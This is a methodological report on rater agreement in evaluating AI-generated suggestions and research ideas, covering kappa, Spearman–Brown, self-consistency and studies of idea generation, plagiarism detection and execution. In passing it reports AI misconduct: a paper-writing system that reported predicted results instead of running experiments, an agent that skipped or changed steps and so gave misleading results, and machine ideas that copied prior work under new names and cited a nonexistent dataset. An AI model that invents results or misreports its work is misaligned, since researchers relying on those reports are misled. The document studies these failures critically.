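#### Testing for shared errors

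When the right answers are known, researchers can check whether errors are independent. Haldar and Hockenmaier had language models judge whether summaries were consistent with their source articles, and ran each model three times with the same instructions. A single run of one model, Qwen 3, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on consistent and inconsistent summaries) of 79.4%. If its runs had made independent mistakes, the formula above would predict agreement of about 0.35 between them, and the majority of three would have been right about 89% of the time. Alpha was actually 0.79 and the majority's accuracy was 80.6%, so the runs mostly repeated one another's mistakes.

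Three people usually share fewer errors than three runs of one model. But in many studies the reviewers come from one hospital, trained in the same specialty and read the same guidelines, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent. The 95% in the first row is best read as an upper estimate for a panel with that kappa.

Evaluators may agree partly because they respond to how detailed a suggestion is. *InsightPro* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) had two language models score AI-generated research ideas, first as short summaries and then as longer proposals with the same core idea. For one set of ideas, the average soundness score rose from 3.79 to 4.08 out of 5, while contribution scores hardly changed. The paper concludes that soundness scores depend mainly on how detailed the description is. A fuller argument may deserve a higher score as a written proposal, but if the scores are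 used to judge the idea, two evaluators who both reward detail will agree for a reason other than the idea's quality.

The same problem affects attempts to validate an automated evaluator by its agreement with people. In that study, three human experts' scores for a sample of ideas correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59. This supports using the model as a substitute for another expert, but it does not show that the experts or the model were right, because all of them could have rewarded the same superficial feature.

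When suggestions have no answer key, researchers can still add a few items of known quality, such as a sound suggestion altered to include a dangerous dose. If reviewers agree closely but miss the dose, their agreement comes from something other than the suggestions' quality. Researchers can also test directly whether a suspected cue, such as length, affects scores by giving some reviewers a short version of a suggestion and others a longer version with the same content. Checking whether scores correlate with length is easier but less conclusive, because better suggestions may need more words.

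### Why an average can be steadier than its reviewers

A kappa of 0.52 describes how well one reviewer's verdicts match another's. The average of several reviewers is more reliable, as in the alert study, because individual quirks partly cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula, which reverses the conversion used there, estimates the improvement. If single reviewers have a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* reviewers has a reliability of

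k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Kappa can substitute for the intraclass correlation here too. For three reviewers with a kappa of 0.52, the result is 1.56 / 2.04, or 0.76. If another three similar reviewers rated the same suggestions, the two panels' averages should therefore correlate at about 0.76. With five reviewers per panel, the correlation would rise to 0.84, and it would take nine to pass 0.9.

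Adding reviewers helps more when scoring individual suggestions than when estimating a system's overall average. Each new opinion improves the suggestion's score, whereas the number of suggestions limits how precise the average can be.

Average ratings can be reliable even when individual raters agree poorly, if there are enough raters. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, describe a company choosing between two filters for stopping a chatbot from answering controversial questions. They took 50 questions that one filter blocked and the other allowed, and asked 80 people whether each called for a subjective or value-based answer, with yes, maybe and no as the options. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.21. But each question received about 16 answers, and the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of roughly 0.81 for the averages, which is higher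 than for averages from three reviewers with "moderate" agreement. Kraus and Kroll also found that the distribution of the 50 averages became more stable as they increased the sample from 100 answers to 800.

With a reliability of 0.76, an average of three ratings can separate the best suggestions from the worst, but its ranking of the middle ones is mostly noise. The error in each suggestion's average is about half the standard deviation of those averages (√(1 − 0.76) = 0.49). Two suggestions would have to differ by about 1.3 standard deviations before a reader could be confident that the higher-scoring one would also score higher with another panel.

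Averaging also does not remove errors that the reviewers share. If all three prefer long suggestions, their average score reflects length more consistently than one reviewer's score, and the formula still gives 0.76.

### Why reviewers disagree

Kraus and Kroll divide disagreement into noise and signal. They say researchers should remove noise, which comes from careless mistakes and unclear instructions, but keep signal, which comes from people's beliefs and experience, because removing it would misrepresent what people think. Differences in strictness are harder to classify, since they may reflect how a reviewer habitually uses the scale or a considered view of what a useful suggestion must achieve.

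The same kappa can result from any of these, but they leave different patterns in the ratings.

| Cause | Typical pattern | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Scattered disagreements, including on obvious items | Repeat some items and include a few with clear answers |
| Differing strictness | Disagreements mostly in one direction | Compare how often each reviewer says yes, and whether they rank items alike |
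| Unclear criteria | Disagreements concentrated on one scale or one type of item | Ask for reasons, clarify the instructions and test them on new items |
| Different views | Reviewers agree with themselves but not with one another | Repeat some items and compare reviewers by background |

#### Carelessness

A careless reviewer usually disagrees with everyone, so it helps to calculate agreement separately for each pair. If A and B agree well but neither agrees with C, C may have been inattentive or may be the only specialist on the panel, so researchers should check C's answers to obvious items before excluding anyone. In the filter study, six of the 86 participants failed a control question, and Kraus and Kroll removed their answers before calculating alpha.

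#### Differing strictness

Vanbelle and colleagues use a hypothetical example in which five obstetricians classify 20 recordings of a baby's heart rate as normal or abnormal. Obstetrician A calls six abnormal, and C calls the same six abnormal plus three more. All three disagreements go the same way, which suggests that C has a lower threshold for "abnormal" but otherwise judges the recordings as A does. Obstetrician E calls 12 abnormal. Even if those 12 included all six of A's, the two would agree on only 14 of the 20 recordings. This difference in strictness alone would limit their Cohen's kappa to 0.44, near the bottom of the "moderate" band.

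Similarly, in Landis and Koch's example, the neurologist from Winnipeg considered multiple sclerosis certain in 84 of the 149 Winnipeg patients, while the neurologist from New Orleans considered it certain in 44 of them.

When scores have several levels, researchers can subtract each reviewer's average from that reviewer's scores before comparing reviewers. If agreement improves a lot, the reviewers mostly differed in how strict they were. This correction is suitable for ranking suggestions, but it hides a problem if the hospital will use a fixed cutoff, because whether a suggestion passes then depends on who reviews it.

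#### Unclear criteria

Reviewers who understand a question differently often agree once someone explains it. Expert reviewers scored the news summaries in the SummEval dataset in two rounds, and Haldar and Hockenmaier report that kappa rose from 0.41 in the first to 0.71 in the second. A rise that large suggests that the experts were capable of closer agreement than they reached in the first round.

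Agreement can also rise between rounds because reviewers have seen or discussed one another's scores and moved towards them. Researchers can check whether the criteria became clearer by having reviewers score new items alone after the discussion. A small pilot is the best time for this check, because researchers won't have to discard ratings from the main study if the instructions turn out to be ambiguous.

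More detailed rules can also make the ratings worse. Kraus and Kroll retell a story about researchers who classified violence on television and concentrated on getting their reviewers to agree. They succeeded, but their rules put *America's Funniest Home Videos*, a programme of comic accidents, in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Few viewers would call the two equally violent. Similarly, a rule that a medical suggestion is useful if it names a specific drug would produce high agreement, but it would count a suggestion as useful even if the drug did not exist.

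#### Different views

How much disagreement to expect depends on what reviewers are judging. Kraus and Kroll use three categories from earlier work on content analysis. *Manifest* content is visible on the surface, like the number of times a name appears, and disagreement about it is error. *Latent pattern* content needs interpretation but has fairly clear guidelines, like identifying an object in a blurred photograph. *Latent projective* content depends on the reviewer's own beliefs and experience, like deciding whether a remark is sexist.

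Reviewing a single machine-generated suggestion can require several kinds of judgment. Reviewers can see directly whether a treatment plan names a dose, but deciding whether it follows a guideline takes some interpretation, and deciding whether its benefits justify its side effects depends partly on values. Reporting agreement for each question is therefore more informative than combining the questions into one coefficient. If reviewers disagree about whether the plan names a dose, something has gone wrong with the study, but if they disagree about whether the benefits justify the side effects, patients and doctors outside the study probably do too.

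When reviewers' opinions really differ, the average score can match none of them. A suggestion that half of the reviewers score 1 and the other half 5 has the same average as one that everyone scores 3, but a hospital should treat the two very differently. The first may be good for one type of clinic and bad for another. Researchers should publish the spread of scores for such suggestions, and recruit enough reviewers from each group to see whether the division follows specialty, experience or workplace.

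### Reviewers who disagree with themselves

Repeated items are the most useful of these checks because they measure *intra-rater reliability*, how consistent a reviewer is with their own earlier judgments. *Inter-rater reliability*, the consistency between reviewers, is hard to interpret without it. If reviewers contradict themselves as often as they contradict one another, there is little reason to think their views differ. Researchers seldom collect data on self-consistency, and Haldar and Hockenmaier found none in existing benchmarks of machine-written text.

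Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had people rate the same research idea twice. They recruited 63 researchers, including 21 faculty members, from six departments at Duke University. Each participant rated six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea, then later rated another six along with the same human idea. The human idea came from a recent paper close to the participant's own field, so it varied between participants. The team did not tell participants that an idea would be repeated. For half of them, the gap between rounds was at least 23 days.

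Participants scored overall quality from 0 to 10. The intraclass correlation between their two scores for the repeated idea was 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.76. Zhang and colleagues estimate that one person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points before anyone could be confident that the change reflected a new opinion rather than ordinary inconsistency.

Consistency varied between the eight more specific scales, which the researchers measured with a weighted kappa:

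| Scale | Agreement with own earlier rating |
|---|---|
| Acceptability | 0.63 |
| Originality | 0.60 |
| Paradigm relatedness | 0.56 |
| Effectiveness | 0.54 |
| Implementability | 0.52 |
| Applicability | 0.42 |
| Implicational explicitness | 0.29 |
| Clarity | 0.28 |

The idea's text did not change between rounds, so the low figure for clarity is surprising. People may have found the idea clearer on a second reading, or been unsure what the scale meant. The changes in overall quality ratings were not explained by the idea's position in the survey, the ideas before it, the time of day, the number of days between rounds or the participant's seniority.

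#### A limit on agreement between people

Self-consistency limits how well different people can agree. Two reviewers could hold exactly the same opinion of every idea and still give scores that vary from day to day. If each reviewer's scores have a correlation of 0.59 with their own earlier scores, the two reviewers' scores will also have a correlation of about 0.59 with each other, because each set contains the same amount of noise. More generally, the correlation between two reviewers cannot be expected to exceed the square root of the product of their self-consistencies.

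If reviewers' self-consistency sets the maximum for agreement between them, agreement of 0.52 with self-consistency of 0.59 is 88% of that maximum. Most of their disagreement would then come from each person's own inconsistency, and requiring 0.8 would be unrealistic unless the study changed the task or averaged several ratings from each person.

0.59 is only a rough guide to that limit in other studies. Because Zhang and colleagues compared 63 people, someone who habitually gives high scores counts as consistent even if they cannot tell good ideas from bad ones. The limit could therefore be lower for a panel's ability to distinguish between ideas. Participants may also have remembered the idea and tried to repeat their first score, which would make them look more consistent than they were, but some may have had good reasons to change their minds. A study can avoid most of this uncertainty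 by having its own reviewers each score 10 or 20 items twice.

#### Inconsistency or drift?

Zhang and colleagues interpret their results as drift in people's standards. The evidence for inconsistency is stronger than the evidence for drift in one direction. Scores for the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on average, but the 95% interval ran from −0.12 to 1.01, which includes zero.

This matters for the study's other main finding. Between the rounds, the researchers used the first set of ratings to adjust how their system selected ideas, and the AI ideas in the second round scored 0.29 points higher. When the researchers subtracted the change in each person's score for the repeated idea, the gain became a loss of 0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. They conclude that the improvement was temporary, but one repeated idea per person is a noisy correction, and the interval means the real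 gain could be larger than the original 0.29. Several repeated ideas per person would have given a clearer answer, although the survey already took 20 to 30 minutes.

### Fifteen pairs of machine-learning papers

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) collected too few human judgments for a kappa of 0.52 to show much. The study simulated a scientific conference with 100 real submissions by people and machine-written papers on the same topics. A language model acting as the reviewers scored the machine-written papers higher. The researchers then asked people whether those papers were better.

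The study used the 15 pairs, each with one human and one machine paper, in which the automated scores most favoured the machine, by an average of about 0.8 points on a ten-point scale. Thirteen people with graduate-level training or more in computer science reviewed between one and four pairs each. Without being told which paper was which, they picked the better one or declared a tie. Two reviewers independently judged each pair. Of the 30 verdicts, 17 (56.7%) favoured the human paper, 10 (33.3%) favoured the machine paper, and three were ties.

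#### How much one pair would change kappa

With verdicts in those proportions, kappa would be about 0.52 if the two reviewers agreed on 11 of the 15 pairs. Agreement on ten pairs would give about 0.40, or "fair", and agreement on 12 would give about 0.64, or "substantial". An approximate 95% interval around 0.52 would run from 0.1 to 0.9, so 15 pairs can provide little information about how well such reviewers agree.

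The 15 pairs are also unusual because their automated scores were far apart. The papers in each pair may have differed in ways that people could easily see, in which case reviewers would agree less on ordinary pairs. Or the scores may have been far apart because the model scored one of the papers wrongly.

#### What the preferences support

The choice of pairs affects the main result even more. The sample consisted of the pairs with the largest gaps in favour of machine papers, where an automated reviewer's mistakes in that direction are likely to be concentrated. A model that was right about most pairs could therefore still look bad in this sample. The check can show that people did not share some of the model's strongest preferences, but not how often the model was wrong across the simulated conference. Estimating that would have required a random sample of pairs.

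Even within this sample, the preference for human papers is uncertain. Leaving out ties, reviewers chose the human paper in 17 of 27 verdicts. If they had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time, and more often after allowing for the tendency of two verdicts on the same pair to match. The evidence against a strong preference for the machine papers is stronger. If people favoured those papers 60% of the time, they would choose them in ten or fewer of 27 verdicts only between 1% and 2% of the time, or slightly more often with the same allowance. So the study gives fairly good evidence that people did not favour the machine papers as the model did, but only weak evidence that they preferred the human ones.

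#### What the reviewers may have had in common

Three of the 13 reviewers were co-authors of the study. They presumably knew its purpose and may have recognised a machine-written paper from its style even without a label. Each reviewer judged one to four pairs, so the co-authors could have supplied between three and 12 of the 30 verdicts. A separate result for the ten volunteers would show whether including the co-authors made a difference. Six of the 13 reviewers had never reviewed a paper before, so their choices may not match those of a real conference.

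The reviewers may also have responded to a shared cue, such as length. Li and colleagues removed figures and appendices from the human papers to hide obvious signs of the source, but the human papers in the simulation were still about a fifth longer on average. Two reviewers who both preferred the longer paper would often agree with each other and choose the human one.

The system that wrote the machine papers saved money by reporting predicted results instead of running its experiments. Reviewers therefore compared papers with real results to papers with invented ones, and had no way to check the results from the text. They could reasonably agree about which paper was better argued, but their verdicts cannot establish which one contained better research.

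## Research ideas judged by rating, by searching for precedents and by carrying them out

Studies of machine suggestions usually end once reviewers have scored the suggestions, so nobody learns whether the best-rated ones were any good. But in one line of work on research ideas, the evaluation went beyond experts' blind ratings of human and machine ideas in 2024. Other experts searched for earlier work that such machine ideas might have copied, and 43 researchers then spent months carrying out a sample of the rated ideas.

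### A blinded comparison in 2024

Si and colleagues asked whether a language model could propose research ideas as well as experts in natural language processing (NLP), the study of software that handles human language. They recruited 49 researchers to write one idea each and 79 to review ideas; 24 people did both. Writers had ten days and earned $300, and the five with the best-rated ideas earned another $1,000. Every idea concerned new ways of prompting language models, because such projects take few enough resources to carry out later.

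Each writer picked one of seven topics, such as factuality or coding, and the researchers generated a machine idea on the same topic, so neither the human nor the machine ideas could benefit from more appealing topics. All the ideas followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them in one style. Reviewers named two preferred topics, and the researchers randomly assigned them ideas within those topics. On average, reviewers rated their familiarity with the topic at 3.7 out of 5 and spent 32 minutes on a review. Together they wrote 298 reviews.

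The machine ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which produced 4,000 rough ideas per topic. The researchers removed near-duplicates, which left about 200 per topic. The model then ranked these by comparing them in pairs, and the top-ranked ideas formed one group. For a second group, the first author picked the best ideas by hand.

The human writers made no such selection. Of the 49, 37 thought of their idea on the spot, and on average the writers placed their idea in the top 43% of their own past ideas, so it was roughly typical. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026) points out that the study compares two whole processes, one with heavy sampling and one with a single idea per person.

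| Score, 1 to 10 | Human ideas | Machine ideas, ranked by the model | Machine ideas, picked by a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The machine's ideas scored significantly higher on novelty than the human ones, whether the researchers counted each review, each idea or each reviewer as one observation. With ideas as the unit, the machine's ideas averaged 5.62 and the human ones 4.86 (p = 0.03). With reviewers as the unit, reviewers scored the model-ranked ideas 0.94 points higher on average than the human ones (p < 0.01). The machine's ideas also scored significantly higher on excitement when reviews or reviewers were the unit, but not when ideas were. The model-ranked ideas did not differ significantly from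 the human ones in feasibility, effectiveness or overall score in any of the tests.

Individual reviewers agreed poorly with one another. Si and colleagues randomly split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half's scores to find the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half placed those ideas the same way. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. By the same measure, agreement was 66.0% for finished papers at one machine-learning conference and 71.9% at another.

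*Navigating Ideation Space* (2026) reanalysed the novelty scores for 98 of the ideas and found a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.236. Two reviewers of the same idea gave it the same score 19.6% of the time and came within one point of each other 49.1% of the time. Each idea had about 2.3 reviews, so the Spearman–Brown formula puts the reliability of its average score at roughly 0.42. More than half of the variation between ideas' average novelty scores was therefore noise. Averaging over 49 ideas greatly reduces this noise, so the original study could still detect a difference of 0.8 points between the groups.

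### Looking for the original

A reviewer who has never seen a method will probably call it novel, even if someone has already published it. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, therefore told 13 NLP researchers to presume that machine-written research documents were plagiarised and to search for the sources.

Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of the 50 documents as new proposals, using code that Si and colleagues had released. Four more were machine ideas that Si and colleagues had printed in full as examples. The other ten were papers by The AI Scientist, a system that automates research from idea to finished paper.

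The experts scored each document's resemblance to earlier work from 1 (completely novel) to 5 (a method that matches one or two earlier papers point by point). A 4 meant that a significant part of the method combined two or three earlier works without credit. Gupta and Pruthi counted scores of 4 and 5 as plagiarism. They emailed the supposed sources' authors and adjusted the scores according to the replies. Twelve documents (24%) still had a 4 or 5 after this check. Another six had a 4 or 5, but the source's authors did not reply. Including these six brings the total to 36%.

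The two tasks led to opposite verdicts on one of the copied documents, "Semantic Resonance Uncertainty Quantification", which proposed a way to estimate how confident a language model should be in its answers. In the 2024 comparison, its overall score averaged 6, compared with an average of 4.85 for model-ranked ideas. Gupta and Pruthi's experts gave it a 5 for copying, because each step corresponded to a step in a 2023 paper under a different name. For example, the paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" had become a "resonance graph". The researchers who wrote the 2023 paper agreed with the experts.

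The 2024 reviewers linked to earlier papers in 80 of their 298 reviews to explain why an idea was not new, so they were not simply careless. Software also has trouble finding a renamed method. The idea generator searched a database for similar papers and compared each proposal with the ten closest, but this removed only about 1% of proposals.

Gupta and Pruthi tested the same kind of check on deliberately disguised copies of 480 papers. It detected 51% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 69% with GPT-4o. When the researchers gave the models the original paper, both recognised about 89% of the copies, so finding the original was the harder part. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, detected none of the 36 copies they submitted to it.

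#### How far to trust the 24%

The experts knew that a machine had written everything, and their instructions encouraged them to look for copying. The published counts show roughly how much this mattered. Source authors replied about 18 documents that the experts had first scored 4 or 5, and six of those scores were lowered to 2 or 3, so a third of the checked accusations failed. If a third of the six unchecked accusations had also failed, 16 documents, or 32%, would count as copied.

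The source authors were not neutral either, because they may have wanted credit for their work. However, anyone can compare a proposal with the paper it supposedly copies, while readers have no similar way to check a novelty score of 6. The experts may also have missed some sources, which would make the true figure higher than 24%. With only 50 documents, sampling error alone gives that estimate a 95% interval of roughly 14% to 37%.

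The lack of human-written documents for comparison is a more serious problem. The study shows that a substantial minority of these machine ideas had close precedents, but not that people's ideas had fewer. People also build closely on earlier work, and one 2024 reviewer described a human idea as an existing method with one extra step. To compare the two, experts would have to search equally hard for precedents of human and machine proposals without knowing which were which. The machine proposals failed to credit earlier work partly because their template had no section for references.

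The machine's lead in novelty ratings could therefore hold if the human ideas were just as derivative. But the ratings measured how new the ideas seemed to reviewers who had about half an hour for each one, and some of those ideas weren't new.

### Carrying out the ideas

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), by the team behind the 2024 comparison, tested whether the ideas from that study worked. The team recruited researchers to turn them into finished projects. Each participant chose some topics and then received a random idea from one of them, which kept people from picking the ideas that looked best. Participants did not learn whether their idea came from a human or a machine. They completed 43 projects, 19 based on human ideas and 24 on machine ideas.

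Participants had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and spent 103 hours on average. They could change details such as datasets, but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know the ideas' sources, read the papers and code and wrote 181 reviews. The next table compares their scores with those the same ideas received in 2024.

| Score, 1 to 10 | Human, before | Human, after | Machine, before | Machine, after |
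|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Before the projects began, the machine ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures. Afterwards the human ideas scored higher on all four, but none of these differences was significant when each project counted as one observation. The machine ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on every measure. The difference was 1.04 points for novelty and 1.83 for effectiveness.

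Si and colleagues also analysed the later scores with each review as one observation, and found that the human projects scored significantly higher on excitement, effectiveness, soundness and overall quality, but not on novelty. These tests treat the four or five reviews of a project as independent and are one-sided, both of which make significance easier to reach. It is safer to conclude that the machine ideas lost their lead, but not that the human ideas were better.

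#### Other explanations for the fall

The second panel judged finished papers and the first judged proposals, so the second might have been stricter. Stricter judging would lower both sides' scores, and comparing the size of the two drops allows for that.

People might also have done a worse job with the machine ideas. Si and colleagues' reviewers scored how closely each project followed its original idea, and the averages were almost the same, at 6.42 for machine ideas and 6.48 for human ones. Code quality averaged 3.58 out of 5 for both. The people who carried out machine ideas knew their topics slightly better but spent less time, at 94 hours compared with 113. The study can't show whether they made less effort or the ideas needed less work.

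Changes to the plans are another possible cause. Participants made about as many changes to the machine ideas (3.1 per idea) as to the human ideas (2.9), but some were more damaging to the machine ideas. Six machine ideas had called for human evaluation of the results, often by native speakers or other experts, and participants replaced this with automatic scoring to save time and money. In at least one case, the human evaluation had been a main reason for the idea's high excitement score. Si and colleagues repeated the analysis without these six ideas and found slightly larger differences between the falls in the machine and human ideas' scores.

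Their analysis of the reviewers' comments suggests a better explanation. Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that a method would work, or said that their opinion depended on the results. Reviewers of the finished projects could see when a method did no better than a simple prompt. They also noticed missing comparisons and high running costs, which the earlier reviewers had rarely mentioned. The participant carrying out one machine idea discovered that it relied partly on a dataset that did not exist, and removed the dataset from the project.

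Regression to the mean probably also explains part of the fall. When ratings are noisy, a group of ideas with unusually high scores will tend to score lower next time. The machine ideas in the execution study had averaged 6.00 for expected effectiveness, compared with 5.48 for all 49 model-ranked ideas. The human ideas in the study had averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for all 49 human ideas.

Starting from those full-group averages instead gives a rough correction. It shrinks the machine ideas' extra fall from 1.83 to 1.04 points for effectiveness and from 1.35 to 0.70 for the overall score, but only from 1.04 to 0.93 for novelty. The correction is too large if the sampled machine ideas really were better than average. Regression to the mean is therefore unlikely to explain the whole fall, but the published differences may overstate how much execution lowered the ideas' scores.

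### Do the ratings predict the results?

The 2024 ratings poorly predicted which source would produce better projects. A laboratory that could fund only five of 50 proposals would also want to know whether ratings can identify the best individual ideas. Si and colleagues measured this by correlating each idea's scores before and after execution.

| Correlation between scores before and after | Machine ideas (24) | Human ideas (19) |
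|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −0.02 | −0.08 |
| Excitement | −0.32 | 0.21 |
| Effectiveness | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Overall | −0.09 | 0.16 |

These values give no evidence that the ratings were useful for choosing projects. But with so few projects, the 95% interval for the 0.17 runs from about −0.25 to 0.54, so there could be no true relationship or a moderately strong one.

Noise in the ratings also limits the correlation between scores before and after execution. Suppose the average scores had a reliability of 0.42 before execution, roughly that of the novelty scores, and 0.6 afterwards. Even if experts' underlying opinion of a proposal predicted the result perfectly, the expected correlation would be only √(0.42 × 0.6), or about 0.5. The study is therefore better evidence against relying on two or three reviewers than against expert judgment in general.

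More reviews would reduce the noise. *Ideation Arena* (2026) collected more than 6,000 votes in which experts compared pairs of machine-generated ideas. Reviewers of the same pair agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time. When the researchers recalculated the ranking of systems from random halves of the panel, it still correlated at 0.98 on average with the full ranking. The ranking is therefore a very reliable record of what such experts prefer, but nobody carried out the ideas to see whether the preferred ones worked better.

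Reviewers' priorities may have been reasonable even when their predictions were wrong. In 2024, an idea's overall score correlated at 0.64 with its expected effectiveness. After execution, the correlation with observed effectiveness was 0.65. Reviewers seem to have cared about effectiveness to a similar degree both times, but the first panel had to guess it. The first panel's overall scores had almost no correlation with feasibility (0.10), so reviewers took few points off ideas that would be hard to carry out.

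The results of the execution study are also ratings. Reviewers had much better evidence because they scored finished papers that reported real experiments, but they still had to judge how exciting or novel the work was. A copied idea could do well in such a study, because an already published method may work well. Searching for precedents and carrying out ideas therefore detect different faults.

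#### Cheaper ways to check

The 43 projects took more than 4,400 hours of work. *IdeaScientist* (2026) notes that carrying out ideas is labor-intensive and that the results depend on the skill of the person doing the work as well as the quality of the idea. Random assignment balances skill between the two groups on average, but it can't show whether a particular project failed because of the idea or the person.

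An automated system can carry out every idea in the same way. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had ten reviewers rate ideas without knowing which method had produced them, then ran the same ideas through a fixed automated research process. This removes differences in how people carry out ideas, but a good idea may fail because it is too hard for the system to implement. Si and colleagues tried something similar in 2024, but their agent often skipped or changed steps, which made its results misleading.

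Researchers can also judge ideas by what scientists later publish. *HindSight* (2026) generated 200 ideas from literature up to a cutoff date and compared them with papers published after it. Ideas that resembled influential papers scored highly, and those that resembled none scored zero. This takes far fewer resources than running experiments, but a good idea that nobody tried also gets zero.

*Evidence-Grounded Frontier Mapping and Agentic Hypothesis Generation in Nanomedicine* (2026) concludes that expert ratings and later publication measure different aspects of quality. Its evidence is indirect. Of four fields, the one where later publications most clearly matched the ideas was also the one where experts agreed least with the system's own scores. A direct test would check whether the ideas that experts rated higher were more likely to match later publications.

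### Newer machine ideas

Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so results obtained with it are now mainly of historical interest as a measure of model ability. Newer studies have not settled how good machine ideas are, partly because the studies use different kinds of human work for comparison.

In *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 11 reviewers scored 192 documents without being told where each came from. Half were papers that people published in 2026, and half were proposals by six language models that could search only earlier literature.

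| Score, 0 to 100 | Published papers | Machine proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 62.5 | 58.2 |
| Contribution | 54.0 | 45.3 |
| Soundness | 49.8 | 38.5 |
| Feasibility | 75.4 | 63.8 |
| Expected success | 70.7 | 50.4 |
| Overall | 49.5 | 38.5 |

The largest gap was in expected success, at 20 points, and the smallest was in presentation. This fits the execution study, where machine ideas looked better as proposals than they turned out to be when carried out. But the human documents had an advantage, because their authors had already done the research, and projects that failed completely were less likely to become papers. The 2024 writers had only a few days to think of something untested, so the difference between the two studies is not evidence that machine ideas have become worse.

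Source blinding also worked poorly. Reviewers called 86% of the machine proposals AI-generated, compared with 39% of the papers, so recognising the source may have affected some scores.

The six models' scores also varied widely. Llama 4 Scout averaged 22.5 overall and DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 46.9, close to the papers' 49.5. DeepSeek's proposals scored higher than the papers on soundness, presentation and contribution, though reviewers saw only 16 DeepSeek proposals. None of the six models was among the strongest available in late 2026.

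Zhong and colleagues used the same reviews to test a weakness of the *HindSight* approach, which gives no credit to good ideas that nobody has pursued. Reviewers gave proposals that matched no 2026 paper an average score of 46.6 for expected success, compared with 54.2 for proposals that matched one. The unmatched proposals were therefore probably weaker on average, rather than opportunities that scientists had missed. However, these scores are only predictions, and nobody carried out the proposals.

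*On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) also used published work as the standard. Two experts compared 50 research questions from published papers with questions by GPT-5.5, without knowing which were which, and judged which were less obvious. One expert chose the human question in 78% of cases and the other in 56%. Two language models given the same comparison chose GPT-5.5's question in 82% and 52% of cases.

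The human questions came from the most cited 10% of papers in their subfields, which makes the comparison demanding. The two experts agreed in 60% of cases. They would have agreed in 49% by chance, given how often each chose the human question, the machine question or a tie, so their kappa is only about 0.21. Both tended to prefer the human questions, but they often disagreed about which of these were better than the machine questions.

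Another study, *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026), found no difference between human and machine proposals, but its reviewers rarely agreed. Three graduate students judged each of 60 pairs, comparing a proposal by a specially trained model with one derived from a published paper. Each side won 25 pairs, and ten were ties. Depending on the question, all three reviewers agreed on only 5% to 12% of the pairs. If they could choose either proposal or a tie, reviewers choosing at random would all agree at least 11% of the time. The even result could therefore mean that the proposals were equally good or that the reviewers could not tell which was better. All three agreed more often, on 27% to 32% of pairs, when they compared the trained model's proposals with those of a model that had only been prompted.

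The 2024 idea generator's ideas still score higher for originality than for feasibility when it runs on newer models. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) compared the generator with four other methods on 40 scientific topics. With GPT-5.4, its ideas scored highest for originality, at 7.16 out of 10, and lowest for feasibility, at 4.37. Language models gave these scores, and their originality ratings correlated at only 0.36 to 0.38 with those of the experts in the 2024 study.
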